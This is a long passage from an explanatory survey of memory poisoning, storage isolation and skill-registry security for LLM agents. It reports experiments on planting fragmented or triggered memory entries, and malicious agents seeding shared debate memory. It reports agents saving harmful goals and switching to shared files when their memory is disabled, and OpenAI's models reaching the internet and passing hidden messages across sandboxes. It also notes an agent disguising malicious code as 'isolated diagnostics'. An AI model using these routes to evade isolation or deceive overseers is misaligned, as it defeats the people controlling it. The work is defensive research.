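| A-MEM | 98.9 / 97.9 | 89.8 / 93.4 | 23.4 / 47.1 | 21.0 / 44.0 | 45.7 / 71.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 / 100.0 | 33.4 / 30.6 | 23.2 / 30.4 | 7.8 / 9.3 | 24.7 / 30.1 |
| Letta | 98.9 / 95.7 | 64.9 / 72.2 | 23.6 / 64.1 | 15.3 / 46.3 | 16.7 / 50.5 |
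| Mem0 | 60.8 / 77.4 | 56.7 / 71.7 | 13.9 / 29.3 | 7.9 / 21.0 | 14.5 / 39.8 |
| Memora | 97.9 / 98.9 | 86.2 / 92.8 | 23.7 / 32.1 | 20.4 / 29.8 | 38.7 / 66.7 |

### Why the memory systems differ

Four of the five systems saved the text almost every time. Mem0 often didn't, probably because it uses a model to extract facts from each session and discards the rest.

The systems differed much more in retrieval. A-MEM saves each session as a note, so a later search can bring back much of the original wording. Memora extracts facts but links each one to a record of the session it came from. In one example, a search returned a harmless fact, and the system followed its link and loaded the planted text too. Graphiti also keeps the full record, but its search returns only short statements about how things are related. In one banking run, the planted text was stored word for word, but the search results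 left it out.

Letta has a small core memory that it loads into every session. The plain text led to an attack in 17% of Letta's runs and in 15% of all later sessions, which suggests that in the runs where it worked, the agent repeated the attack in most of its tasks. With A-MEM, attacks occurred in more runs but in a smaller share of the sessions within each run. In the mixed series, attacks on the other four systems became rarer over successive sessions, while Letta's rate stayed at about 15% after more than 30 sessions.

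But Letta did best when its memory already held 48 earlier conversations. It then retrieved the planted text in 8% of later sessions, down from 56%, and the agent never acted on it. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories affect what gets into the core. Memora showed the opposite pattern, with the attack appearing in only 5% of later sessions but across 45% of runs.

The comparison is between complete products, so it can't isolate the effect of how each one stores information. The products also differed in how much they retrieved, with A-MEM returning at most 5 notes per search and Mem0 up to 20 facts. The agent's model also made a large difference. When the agent ran on GLM-5.3-Flash instead, Letta retrieved the same tuned text in every later session, but the agent acted on it in only 15% of them.

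Acting on a poisoned memory can create another one, because the memory system also saves a record of what the agent did. The researchers left retrieved memories out of these records so that the system couldn't save the same entry again. Later copies still turned up in an average of 28% of the sessions that retrieved the plain text and 50% of those that retrieved the tuned text. Deleting the first entry would therefore often leave others behind. The agent may also mistake several entries that agree for an established rule.

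### Four ways of writing to memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, looked more closely at how planted text gets into memory, using a benchmark called MPBench. They distinguish four ways:

- The agent reads text that tells it to remember something, and obeys.
- The agent's standing instructions tell it to keep anything relevant, and it decides that the text qualifies.
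- The context window fills up or the session ends, and the scaffold has the model condense the session into a summary for memory.
- The agent finishes a task and turns what it did into a reusable skill.

Only the first way requires something that looks like a command. A false fact can enter memory because it seems useful, and a claim repeated across several documents can seem important enough to include in the summary. A skill can include a step that an attacker inserted into the original task. If the agent later refines its skills, it may keep that step because the step has always run without errors.

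Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. The planted content reached OpenClaw's memory in 34% of cases on average and Hermes's in 67%. Once there, it influenced a later session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% in Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each of the five attack types, out of six, that apply to both systems and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 44% for Hermes.

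The researchers conclude that agents that write and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit. Hermes has looser rules about what to save, and it condenses its memory at 2,200 characters, a limit an attacker can easily reach. It also puts its saved memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent decides to search.

This explanation is plausible, and Letta's core memory shows a similar risk. But comparing two systems that differ in many ways, using only one model, can't show how much each design choice contributes. A better test would take one agent and change only how readily it saves or loads memories. If the explanation holds, developers face a tradeoff, because saving and loading more is also how they make memory useful.

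### Fragments and triggers

The planted text in MemoryDojo is a fairly direct request for what the attacker wants. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also tests entries that look harmless when the agent saves them. Its 1,227 cases fall into three levels.

In an invented example, an office agent orders the team's lunch by emailing a café. An attacker wants to stop the lunches from arriving by diverting the orders to an address nobody reads. At the first level, a single memory entry gives this false address as the café's new one. The entry contradicts the address the agent already has, and the harm is visible in the entry itself.

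At the second level, the attacker spreads the idea over several entries. One is a note that last week's lunch arrived cold, another is a claim that food stays warmer when it comes from inside the building, and a third is an order address for a kitchen on the fifth floor. None of them contains an instruction to change anything, but an agent that reads all three may well switch to the new kitchen.

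At the third level, one entry lists the fifth-floor kitchen as the source of lunches for visitors. The entry has no effect until the user asks for lunch with a visitor, perhaps weeks later, and the agent sends the order to the false address.

Without any defence, ten models gave the attacker's answer in 45% of first-level cases, 52% of second-level cases and 77% of third-level cases. Attacks that use fragments can fail in practice because the system loads only three memories for each question and may miss a fragment. These attacks succeeded much more often when Gao and colleagues let the system load more memories.

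To confirm that the planted entries caused the wrong answers, the researchers deleted them from memory and reran the search and the question. The correct answer returned in 96%, 91% and 93% of the poisoned cases at the three levels. This is good evidence that the entries were the cause, because nothing else in storage changed.

They also measured how the fragments work together. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the drops in similarity to the attacker's answer after removing one fragment or the other, and Δ₁₂ is the drop after removing both, then:

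interaction = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂

Removing both fragments lowered the similarity by 0.478 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drops from removing each fragment separately add up to 0.654, and the difference of 0.176 is the interaction. This would be expected if the attack often needs both fragments, in which case a defence may not have to find them all.

The success rates may be somewhat too high because they rely on a word-matching rule to identify the attacker's answers. In a sample that people also labelled, the rule counted 63 answers as poisoned that people had labelled ambiguous.

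### What a check can know when an entry arrives

Many defences inspect each entry before saving it. The check can use the entry, its source and the memories already stored, but not entries or questions that come later.

Gao and colleagues' consistency check is a clear example. It compares a new entry with trusted memories and computes a risk score:

risk = 0.45 × shared wording + 0.35 × conflicting details + 0.20 × update language

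The details are items such as email and web addresses, and update language means words such as "replace" or "switch". The check rejects anything that scores above 0.58. The false change of address in the lunch example gets the full 0.35 and 0.20, so even slight overlap with the trusted entry is enough to reject it. The note about cold lunches has no address or update language, so it can't score more than 0.45 however much of its wording matches, and the check will always let it through.

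Better scoring can't completely solve this. The fifth floor may really have a kitchen that caters for visitors, and an accurate entry about it could have exactly the same words and source as the poisoned one. A check based on words and source would have to accept both or reject both. The entries differ in whether the address is genuine, which can't be determined from the entry itself, and the poisoned one causes harm only when the agent uses it.

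In practice, checks at writing still catch some second- and third-level attacks. The last fragment arrives when the others are already in storage, so a capable check could work out what they imply together. A third-level entry often states its own trigger, which may look suspicious. These are the results for some of the 12 defences that Gao and colleagues tested, in percent:

| Defence | Correct without poison | Poisoned, level 1 | Poisoned, level 2 | Poisoned, level 3 | Poisoned, all |
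|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 62.6 |
| Consistency check at writing | 93.7 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 20.1 |
| Language model as judge at writing | 93.8 | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 | 17.8 |
| Cleaning entries before saving | 93.0 | 8.4 | 29.8 | 37.0 | 27.3 |
| Filter for statistically unusual text | 61.3 | 50.5 | 45.2 | 68.8 | 58.6 |
| Ranking by source at retrieval | 94.0 | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 | 52.4 |
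| Two checks at writing plus ranking by source | 93.8 | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 10.7 |

The consistency check nearly eliminated first-level attacks but left more than a fifth of second-level attacks and more than a quarter of third-level attacks. Ranking by source, which gives less weight to entries from tools and other agents, worked well against fragments because it only had to push one of them out of the top three. It did little against a complete entry that closely matched the question.

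The best result came from combining checks at different stages. In *MAPLE-Guard*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also found that checking at more stages helped teams of agents with private and shared memories. On a test based on AppWorld, a filter that worked only at retrieval defended successfully in 65.0% of cases. Adding checks when agents save an entry, move it to shared memory or reuse another agent's entry raised this to 88.4%. But the system adjusted its trust in entries by using the benchmark's answer key to check whether the tasks involving them had gone well, and a company running real agents would usually have no such key.

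### What the defences cost

With most of the defences in the table, the agents answered about 94% of ordinary questions correctly, the same as without them. But these questions depend on information that was in memory from the start, which the consistency check accepts without examining, so the test provides little evidence about what happens to honest new entries. If the café really did change its address, the true announcement could get the same high score as the false one.

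Gao and colleagues set the adjustable thresholds aiming to keep 85% of harmless memories in a separate sample. Users would probably notice losing the rest, about one in seven. The researchers also tried rejecting every new entry. This cut poisoned answers to 3.7%, but the agents correctly answered only 2.2% of questions that depended on a genuine update.

Dash and colleagues tested four existing filters that screen incoming text for prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of attacks with obvious signs, such as commands or repetition, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. DataFilter flagged 53% of harmless inputs and only 23% of attacks. Three of the filters, after being retrained or adapted for memory poisoning, still caught only 48% to 62% of attacks and flagged 3% to 9% of harmless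 inputs.

### Between sessions and between agents

MemoryDojo, MPBench and MemPoison show poisoned memory passing between sessions of one agent, but none shows it spreading from one agent to another. MemPoison includes 233 cases where the planted entry is labeled as coming from another agent, although no second agent is running. MPBench excludes memory shared by several users.

Ahn and Chang (2026) tested shared memory in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*. Three agents debate a question, and when the team gets it right, the system saves the debate for all of them to use later. One agent is malicious. In up to three of ten earlier debates, it helps the team reach the right answer while adding false guidance about a future question. Because the team answered correctly, the system saves the false guidance with the rest of the debate.

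In the most informative condition, an honest agent replaces the malicious one before the later question arrives, so only the saved debate can mislead the team. With OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-nano, the team changed from the right answer to the attacker's on 23% of difficult academic questions, 60% of questions about common misconceptions and 49% of medical questions. When the malicious agent made the same claim during the debate, with nothing planted in memory, the figures were 4%, 18% and 12%. This shows one agent's false content reaching others through a shared store, where it misled the team more often than it did as one member's opinion.

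The malicious agent knew in advance which question would be asked, which made the attack easier. G-Memory, a more selective memory system, reduced the effect of the saved debates alone to between 10% and 18%. With G-Memory on the questions about misconceptions, making the claim directly worked better than planting it in memory.

A habit can pass between agents through shared memory without an attacker. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) rewarded one agent for long answers and let a second agent read its saved work. The second agent's answers also became longer with an older DeepSeek model, but not with a newer one or with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study was small, with only one run on Claude, so it shows that this can happen but not that it is common.

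Other experiments study spread between agents that don't share a memory. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), agents exchange messages in pairs and keep their own files between sessions. If each contact passes an idea on with probability p, the idea tends to spread when agents meet more than 1/p others. In one example, p was still about 16% at the third step, so the idea would need more than six contacts per agent to keep spreading. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that saved their harmful goals in memory for a later agent. When the researchers switched off the memory tool, some agents used shared files instead.

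Poisoned memory can also spread through ordinary documents, even between assistants whose memories are completely private. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), simulated users ask their own assistants to read and write files, then exchange those files with each other. An assistant that reads a poisoned file may save the attacker's goal in its memory and later write it into a new file for someone else. In groups of 3 to 12 assistants, a goal that started in one file reached an average of 38% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

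The main version of this attack needs internet access, because each assistant sends its new files to the attacker's server, which restores the full planted text. Developing it for GPT-5.6 Luna took about 4,000 trial runs. But in one larger simulation, a single poisoned file kept reaching new assistants for 41 time steps, and 22 of the 30 infections traced back to it. Resetting an assistant's memory gave no lasting protection, because the next poisoned file could infect it again. A check before saving caught every infected memory from the main attack, but it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless notes that were worded like instructions.

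## Separating agents' storage

Keeping agents' storage separate prevents an agent from being misled by files it can't read, whether they contain planted lies or honest mistakes. This protection works even when checks on new memory entries misclassify harmful ones, as even good checks often do. But separation also prevents agents from using each other's helpful files, so anyone who runs many agents has to decide how much to separate.

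### Worktrees and clones

Programming agents often work on the same project at the same time. If they share a folder, one agent could overwrite another's changes or break a file while the other is testing it. To prevent this, many tools give each agent its own worktree, an extra project folder created with the version-control program Git. The worktrees all use the same repository, normally a hidden folder inside the main project folder, where Git keeps the project's history.

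According to Git's manual, a new worktree shares everything with the original repository except a few files of its own. These include HEAD, which records which version of the project the folder is on, and the index, which lists the changes that will go into the next commit, or saved version. The branches (separate lines of work), settings and hooks come from the common repository, according to Git's notes on repository layout. Hooks are scripts that Git runs automatically at certain moments, such as just before a commit. A few references belong to a single worktree, but other worktrees can read them through special paths.

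Chaplinsky (2026), in *Git worktrees are not an isolation boundary for coding agents*, used ordinary Git commands to show how one agent could affect the developer and other agents through the shared part of a repository. An agent that set its email address would also change the address on the developer's commits. An agent that restored work from the stash, where Git keeps unfinished changes, could take another agent's changes by accident. An agent could also install a hook that would run on the developer's machine at the next commit. Putting the agent in a container (a restricted environment for running programs) doesn't prevent this if the agent can still write to the shared repository.

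Agents can pass capabilities to each other through Git even when it works as intended. Worktrees keep agents from overwriting each other's open files. They also make cooperation easy, because when one agent commits a repair, every other agent on the same repository can use it immediately.

A full clone gives each agent its own repository, with its own branches, settings, stash and hooks. Agents then exchange work only when one pushes commits to a central repository and another fetches them. The central repository is typically one with no project folder attached, a type described in Git's documentation. A person or an automatic test can check the work before another agent fetches it. Chaplinsky measured the overhead of a properly isolated clone and found it was no higher than a worktree's, even though each clone needs access to the whole history.

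A clone separates only what Git manages. Two agents running under the same user account on one machine may still be able to open each other's folders, and an agent with permission to push to every branch can overwrite other agents' work in the central repository. The operator has to restrict both folder access and push permissions for clones to keep the agents' files separate.

### Private memory beside shared repositories

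Letta, whose memory system was one of the five in MemoryDojo, uses clones to share some of its agents' memory and keep the rest private. According to Letta's *Shared memory*, each agent has its own storage, called MemFS, for its identity, skills and long-term memory. An organization can also create shared repositories for material such as team conventions, research and plans, and attach each one to the agents that need it.

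Suppose ten customer-service agents share a repository that contains a 30-day refund rule, and one of them changes it to 14 days. The change exists only in that agent's clone until the agent commits it and pushes it to Letta's cloud. The other nine get it when they next pull, and until then they may give customers the old answer. If the new rule is wrong, the delay gives someone a chance to catch it, but the procedure that Letta documents has no review between the push and the pull, so in practice the agents share a writable store with a delay.

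Private memory limits how far a bad entry can spread. A poisoned line in one agent's MemFS stays with that agent unless it copies the line into a shared repository. Private memory can also keep one user's preferences away from another user's agent, which seems sensible given Hu and colleagues' results with shared preferences. But skills are private by default too, so if one agent works out how to log in to a difficult system, the others will have to work it out again unless the first agent puts the method in a shared repository.

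An agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) lists the location and top-level files of each attached repository. An agent that adds a top-level file can therefore show a few words to every attached agent through the file's name, much as OpenAI's agents did with folder names on the package server. Letta's cloud agents can also use a built-in skill to create, attach and detach repositories, so they can change which agents share them unless the organization restricts this.

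### OpenAI's rebuilt research environment

In July, OpenAI's agents had separate sandboxes but could all write to the same package server. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff soon restored limited code execution, then reviewed workloads one by one to decide which could resume. They removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back permanent permissions. OpenAI says meeting the new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

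The new design in OpenAI's technical report assumes that any single sandbox, service or machine may fail, possibly because of an undiscovered flaw. High-risk code has to run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. According to the technology news site The Stack, a small virtual machine of this kind has its own kernel, the core of an operating system. An agent that takes over this kernel still has to get through the software that separates the virtual machine from the physical one. It could still escape, but only by combining more flaws.

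Two sets of network controls then limit what the code can connect to. One works at the sandbox level and the other at the level of the surrounding cluster, so the second should still hold if an agent defeats the first. For example, if each set failed against one attempt in 100 and the failures were unrelated, both would fail against one attempt in 10,000. But real failures may well be related. If both sets allow connections to the same service, an agent that takes over that service gets past both.

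For this reason, OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach. This change deals most directly with July's problem. It is also adding controls to prevent a workload from changing its own network limits, whereas Letta's agents can change their own attachments.

Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI's advanced models now train with a stored copy of the web. They can practise searching and browsing, but the pages will gradually go out of date. According to Huxiu's Chinese article *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), agents in this environment can share specified resources if they have permission to collaborate, while everything else stays separate.

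The August measures did not stop a model from getting onto the internet on September 20, and OpenAI suspended its main training for almost two weeks. The company still can't cut every outside connection, because it needs some to collect logs and performance data and to manage sign-ins.

OpenAI then told its most powerful models, including GPT-6 Astra Cyber, to try to break out of the new environment. The tests used hundreds of billions of tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, test agents still found ways to communicate across isolated tasks. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found, contributed security patches to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, and added systems to detect hidden communication.

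Most of the communication tests gave the agents hints, according to Huxiu. Hints help testers find weaknesses, but tests that use them can't show how often an agent would communicate like this during ordinary work. Kitson reports that OpenAI's monitors currently catch every attempt to get around its security. This can only refer to attempts that OpenAI knows about, and the company accepts that stronger models may find new weaknesses. A hidden channel with little capacity would be slow to pass on the 6,000 files from the July board, but it could still be dangerous because a stolen password is only a few characters long.

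This kind of isolation is also mainly for research, since an agent can't book a real flight in a stored copy of the web. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, prescribes sandboxes for models during research, but alignment tests and close monitoring for models in internal use.

### Caches, logs and package services

An operator who separates agents' folders can easily overlook other places where they leave information, since an agent can write to a service without saving a file. The operator needs to check whether anything one agent does can change what another later sees.

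A cache can carry short messages if requests leave names in it that other agents can list, as they did on OpenAI's package server. Logs can also carry messages, because many services record the text of each request, including names and error messages that the sender chose. If agents can read the log to find out why a build failed, they can also read whatever other agents put there. A log that only staff can read doesn't connect the agents directly, but it could still carry messages between them if a model summarized it for them.

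A package service may accept uploads as well as keep copies of downloads, and the programs that use it often install and run what they receive. One agent's code could therefore run in another agent's sandbox before the second agent or a person has read it.

Agents could also pass material to each other through OpenAI's cached web access if one agent's request can add a page that others will then see. They couldn't if staff fill the cache in advance and agents can only read it. OpenAI bans high-risk workloads from direct internet access and allows live fetching for other research only case by case, according to its August report, so the risk should be greatest where live fetching is allowed.

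Separate caches would solve this, but they cost more to run. If 1,000 agents each needed the same 2 gigabytes of packages, private caches would take up 2 terabytes in total, and the service would have to supply each package 1,000 times. Sharing a single read-only collection avoids this duplication, but agents then can't install anything that staff left out.

### What each choice gives up

An operator can choose between four basic arrangements, or use different ones for different kinds of file:

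| Arrangement | Who can change what other agents read | When a useful repair reaches the others |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | Nobody | Never |
| Read-only snapshot | The operator | In the next snapshot, if the operator includes it |
| Separate copies merged after review | Any agent, with a reviewer's approval | After the review |
| Common writable store | Any agent with access | Immediately, or when the others next update their copies |

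Preventing all sharing between agents makes sense for a test meant to measure what each agent can do by itself, as OpenAI's July test was. In ordinary work, it can waste a lot of effort. If one agent needs an hour to discover that a build requires an older library, 999 others with the same problem could spend another 999 hours rediscovering it.

A read-only snapshot avoids this repetition for anything the operator knew when making it. All agents start with the same library and can't alter each other's copies, but a fix that one agent finds later doesn't reach the others. A mistake in the snapshot also reaches every agent, though the operator can correct it for all of them by issuing a new one. OpenAI's stored web is a snapshot in this sense, as long as agents can't add to it.

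When each agent has its own copy, it can write freely, and a reviewer decides which changes the other agents receive. Clones with a protected central branch work this way, as did SkillClaw with its nightly tests. However, the amount of reviewing can become a problem. If 1,000 agents each proposed three changes a day and each change took five minutes to check, reviewing one day's changes would take 250 hours.

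A model could do much of the reviewing, but it would usually have to run a skill to review it usefully, because bad skills are hard to spot by reading them. Git can report when two agents have edited the same lines differently, but it can't detect contradictions between notes in separate files.

A common writable store restricts useful sharing the least. Agents can warn each other about a failed experiment in time for the others to avoid it, as OpenAI's agents did. But nobody can stop a bad entry before the first reader acts on it. Git worktrees count as a common store despite their separate folders, because every agent can write to the shared repository.

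A company could reasonably give its agents private memory for user preferences, a read-only library of tested skills, and a small writable store for each team. How far a file can spread depends heavily on the size of those teams.

### Counting writers and readers

One way to compare stores is to count the ordered pairs of agents in which the first can write something that the second can read. The pairs are ordered because a file passing from agent A to agent B is a different event from one passing from B to A. If all N agents use one store, each can write for the N − 1 others:

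pairs in one common store = N × (N − 1)

If 1,000 agents share one store, there are 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 pairs in which one agent can pass a file directly to another. If the operator divides the agents into 50 groups of 20, each with its own store, there are 50 × 20 × 19 = 19,000 pairs, or about 1.9% as many. A poisoned file can then directly reach 19 other agents instead of 999.

The same division also holds back useful files. If each agent has a 1 in 200 chance of discovering a certain repair by itself, 1,000 agents with one common store have a 99.3% chance that at least one of them finds it and makes it available to all. If each group of 20 has its own store, the chance for each group is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, so on average only about 95 of the 1,000 agents would have access to the repair. The figures would be the same for a harmful file that each agent had a 1 in 200 chance of writing,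 because dividing agents at random can't favour useful files over harmful ones.

Grouping agents by the work they do should lose less of the benefit of sharing. Belikova and colleagues' revised PDF skills didn't carry over between jobs, so project managers' agents and data scientists' agents might lose little by having separate libraries. But agents with similar work can also have similar reasons to misbehave. Leaving a group unsupervised would be particularly risky if all its agents were stuck on unsolved tasks, like those that dominated OpenAI's July board.

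The count covers only direct transfer, and a few connections between groups can undo much of the separation. If one of the 1,000 agents has access to all 50 stores, it adds 1,960 pairs and brings the total to 20,960, still only about 2.1% of 999,000. But that agent can now copy a file from any group to any other. A Letta agent with several repositories attached could link groups in this way. If all 50 groups use a package cache that every agent can read and write to, the total returns to 999,000, even if every group has its own folders and memory.

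## Recording where a shared file came from

However an operator divides up storage, some files will still pass between agents through a reviewed branch, a read-only library or a public registry. Somebody has to decide whether to trust each file and, if one turns out to be bad, find its copies and anything agents built on them. Provenance records help with both. Public skill registries are a good place to see what happens when those records are incomplete, because almost anyone can publish a skill there and strangers' agents then act on it.

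Most of the audits cover ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub listed 65,175 skills in June 2026, 63% of them created in March and April.

### Malicious skills and honest mistakes

Published figures for the share of malicious skills range from about one in a thousand to one in five. The high figures date from early 2026, when a campaign called ClawHavoc added many malicious skills to a much smaller registry. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), twelve accounts published at least 1,184 malicious skills, 677 of them from a single account. The skills had names similar to those of popular skills and told agents to find passwords and keys and send them to the attackers. An attacker needed only a skill file and an account more than a week old to publish.

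*SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco's count of over 800 ClawHavoc skills, roughly 20% of ClawHub, which implies a registry of about 4,000 skills. *SkillSieve* (2026) cites an audit of 2,857 skills in which 341 were malicious, 335 of them from the ClawHavoc campaign. Without that campaign, about 0.2% of the skills would have been malicious instead of 12%.

A much larger study examined 98,380 skills from public registries and confirmed from their behaviour that 157 were malicious. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, reviewed those 157 and found clear intent to harm the user in only 95, or about 0.1% of the full sample. They judged 34 of the others harmless and the rest risky or ambiguous. They didn't recheck the skills that had passed, so their review could lower the count of malicious skills but not raise it.

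Honest authors also publish dangerous skills. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, screened 48,682 ClawHub skills for unintentional flaws, then read all 3,428 cases that their four main detectors had flagged. Many of the warnings were false alarms:

| What the screen looked for | Flagged skills | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|
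| Author's code that could run commands hidden in the agent's input | 848 | 315 (37.1%) |
| Vulnerable package that the skill really uses | 1,419 | 627 (44.2%) |
| Vulnerable package function that the agent's input can reach | 1,419 | 47 (3.3%) |
| Installation section that says to download a script and run it at once | 202 | 192 (95.0%) |
| Password or key printed where the agent will read it | 433 | 22 (5.1%) |

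About half of the skills whose packages the tools could identify relied on an outdated version with a publicly known vulnerability, but an agent's input could reach the vulnerable part in only 3% of those skills. Flaws in the skills' own code affected 0.6% of all skills and were far easier to exploit. The researchers tried to exploit 22 of these flaws in a sandbox and succeeded with 21.

Li and colleagues also had an agent running on GPT-4o mini, a small older model, use 200 of the flagged skills while reading content with planted instructions. The attacker's command ran for 48.5% of the skills. In almost all of these cases, the agent's own command shell ran the command before the skill had started, and the attack reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 5.0%. Repairing every skill would therefore have stopped few of these attacks.

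### Scanners and false alarms

Registry staff can't read tens of thousands of skills by hand, so many registries rely on automatic scanners. Yang and colleagues tested six scanners, four of which public registries use, on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Skill-vetter, a set of instructions for a coding agent, performed best overall, but no registry uses it. Running on a small Qwen model, it missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. With GPT-5.4, it caught slightly more malicious skills but flagged 30.8% of the harmless ones. ClawHub's rule-based scanner flagged no harmless skills but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones.

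Even a false-alarm rate of 6.3% is a problem when malicious skills are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 skills are malicious. A scanner with skill-vetter's better error rates would flag 93 of them and about 6,300 harmless skills, so about one warning in 70 would be right. Some of the harmless skills in the test closely resembled malware, so the false-alarm rate may be lower in practice. But users already see many warnings. One of ClawHub's scanners, NVIDIA's skillspector, recommends against installing 45.8% of the skills there.

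Many false alarms come from judging an action without considering its purpose. In Yang and colleagues' analysis, the largest group of false alarms, 36%, involved access to credentials or local data. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill because the skill sent a key to the calling service that had issued it, which is how logging in normally works.

Xiong and Zhang found that ClawHub's three scanners at the time disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked. Two people then judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts. The scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look. A skill could need a closer look without being malicious, and the sample came from only 276 skills that had stayed unchanged since March, so the rates may not hold for the whole registry. Still, a clean result from all three scanners was weak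 reassurance, because the reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged.

### What a user can learn from a listing

Nearly every ClawHub listing (99.8%) names an owner, but the owner is an account, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* found no marketplace that tied publications to verified identities. User feedback is little help, since 78% of the listings have no stars or comments. A carefully kept library of 163 skills, described in *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), still has four that name no author, and its makers warn that version numbers don't show how thoroughly anyone reviewed a skill.

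A user usually can't tell whether a person or an agent wrote a skill, because none of the listing fields that Xiong and Zhang describe records this. The owner may have written the text, asked an agent for it or copied it from somebody else. Li and colleagues found 2,538 groups of near-identical skills on ClawHub, and about a fifth of the groups they sampled included skills by different authors. *SkillTrace* (2026) tries to recover links between skills afterwards by comparing their wording, code and operating steps. *SkillWiki* (2026) records these links from the start. Agents do most of the proposing, reviewing and releasing there, and users can inspect each skill's sources, tests and earlier versions.

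Later changes are just as hard to follow. The public Git repository that held ClawHub's published skills became inaccessible between March and June 2026, so outsiders lost access to its history. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) matched 3,709 skills in software projects to originals on another registry, skills.sh. About 70% were almost exact copies, and the projects never modified 53% of them after adopting them. The copies rarely picked up later changes to the original, so an author's fix to a dangerous line may reach very few existing users.

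Six months after their first scan, Li and colleagues checked the vulnerable packages again. Skill authors had upgraded or removed the package in only 1.7% of cases, although 55% of the affected skills had a new version by then. A recent version is therefore poor evidence that someone has fixed old problems.

### What a useful record contains

An agent's twelve-line script for repairing a build could have a record like this:

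| Part of the record | Invented entry | What an operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Run 4471, with its model and scaffold versions | Find other files from the same run |
| Inputs | The build log and a web page about the library | Find files that relied on a bad source |
| Exact contents | The script's hash | Check whether a copy has changed |
| Approver | An engineer's name and the tests they ran | Ask who checked it, and how |
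| Readers | Runs 4502 and 4519 | Find agents that a bad script may have affected |

A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. An engineer who approves a hash therefore approves one exact version of the file. If an agent later adds a line that copies a password, the file's hash will no longer match the approved one.

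Whoever writes a shared file can't record which runs will read it, because those runs happen later. Each later run therefore has to log the hash of every file it loads. A list of installed skills can't replace this log because, as Xia and colleagues point out, it doesn't show which skills were used in a particular run. When they rated how completely eight agent systems handled skills, 14 of the 15 partial or unclear ratings concerned recording evidence and using it to improve skills.

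Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a record for code that covers most of the table. They work at JFrog, which has a commercial interest in the idea and makes the package server that OpenAI's agents misused. The record is a signed statement that links a Git commit to the logs of the agent sessions that produced it, with a hash of each log. It can list the model, tools, guidelines and tasks. It must name a responsible owner, but naming a human reviewer is optional. They describe the design but report no results from using it.

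### Signatures and build records

A hash alone doesn't show who vouches for a file, because someone who replaces the file can replace the published hash too. A digital signature links the file to a signer, who uses a private key to compute the signature from the file's contents. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that version.

An ordinary Git author name has no such protection. Git copies it from a setting that an agent can change to any name. The commit message is also free text. Wijk and colleagues found that an agent attacking Hugging Face had described malicious code as "isolated diagnostics". Git identifies each commit by a hash, which fixes its contents, and can add a signature. But Kainan and Hershman note that even then, the history does not record the model and tools behind the change.

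Signing is useful only if people can manage the keys, and long-lived private keys are easy to lose or steal. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids them. As *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains, a publisher logs in through an existing identity, such as an automated build account on GitHub, and receives a short-lived certificate. The publisher then signs the file, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. A user checks the file against this log instead of keeping a list of trusted keys. The log shows who signed the file but not which registry supplied the user's copy.

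A signature on a finished file also doesn't show how the file was made. The in-toto framework records this in signed statements about each step. Each statement identifies the output by its hash and contains a claim about it, such as that a certain test or build step produced it. A user's software can then compare the recorded steps with those the project was supposed to follow. SLSA specifies what to record about a build. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists these details as the builder's identity, the instructions and settings, and the hashes of the packages used, all stored as an in-toto statement.

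If a skill includes a compiled program, SLSA can tie the program to its source code and build service, in-toto provides the format for that record, and Sigstore can supply the signature. But much of a skill is text that nobody compiles. The closest thing it has to a build is the agent session that wrote it. These tools don't cover that session, and Kainan and Hershman want to fill that gap.

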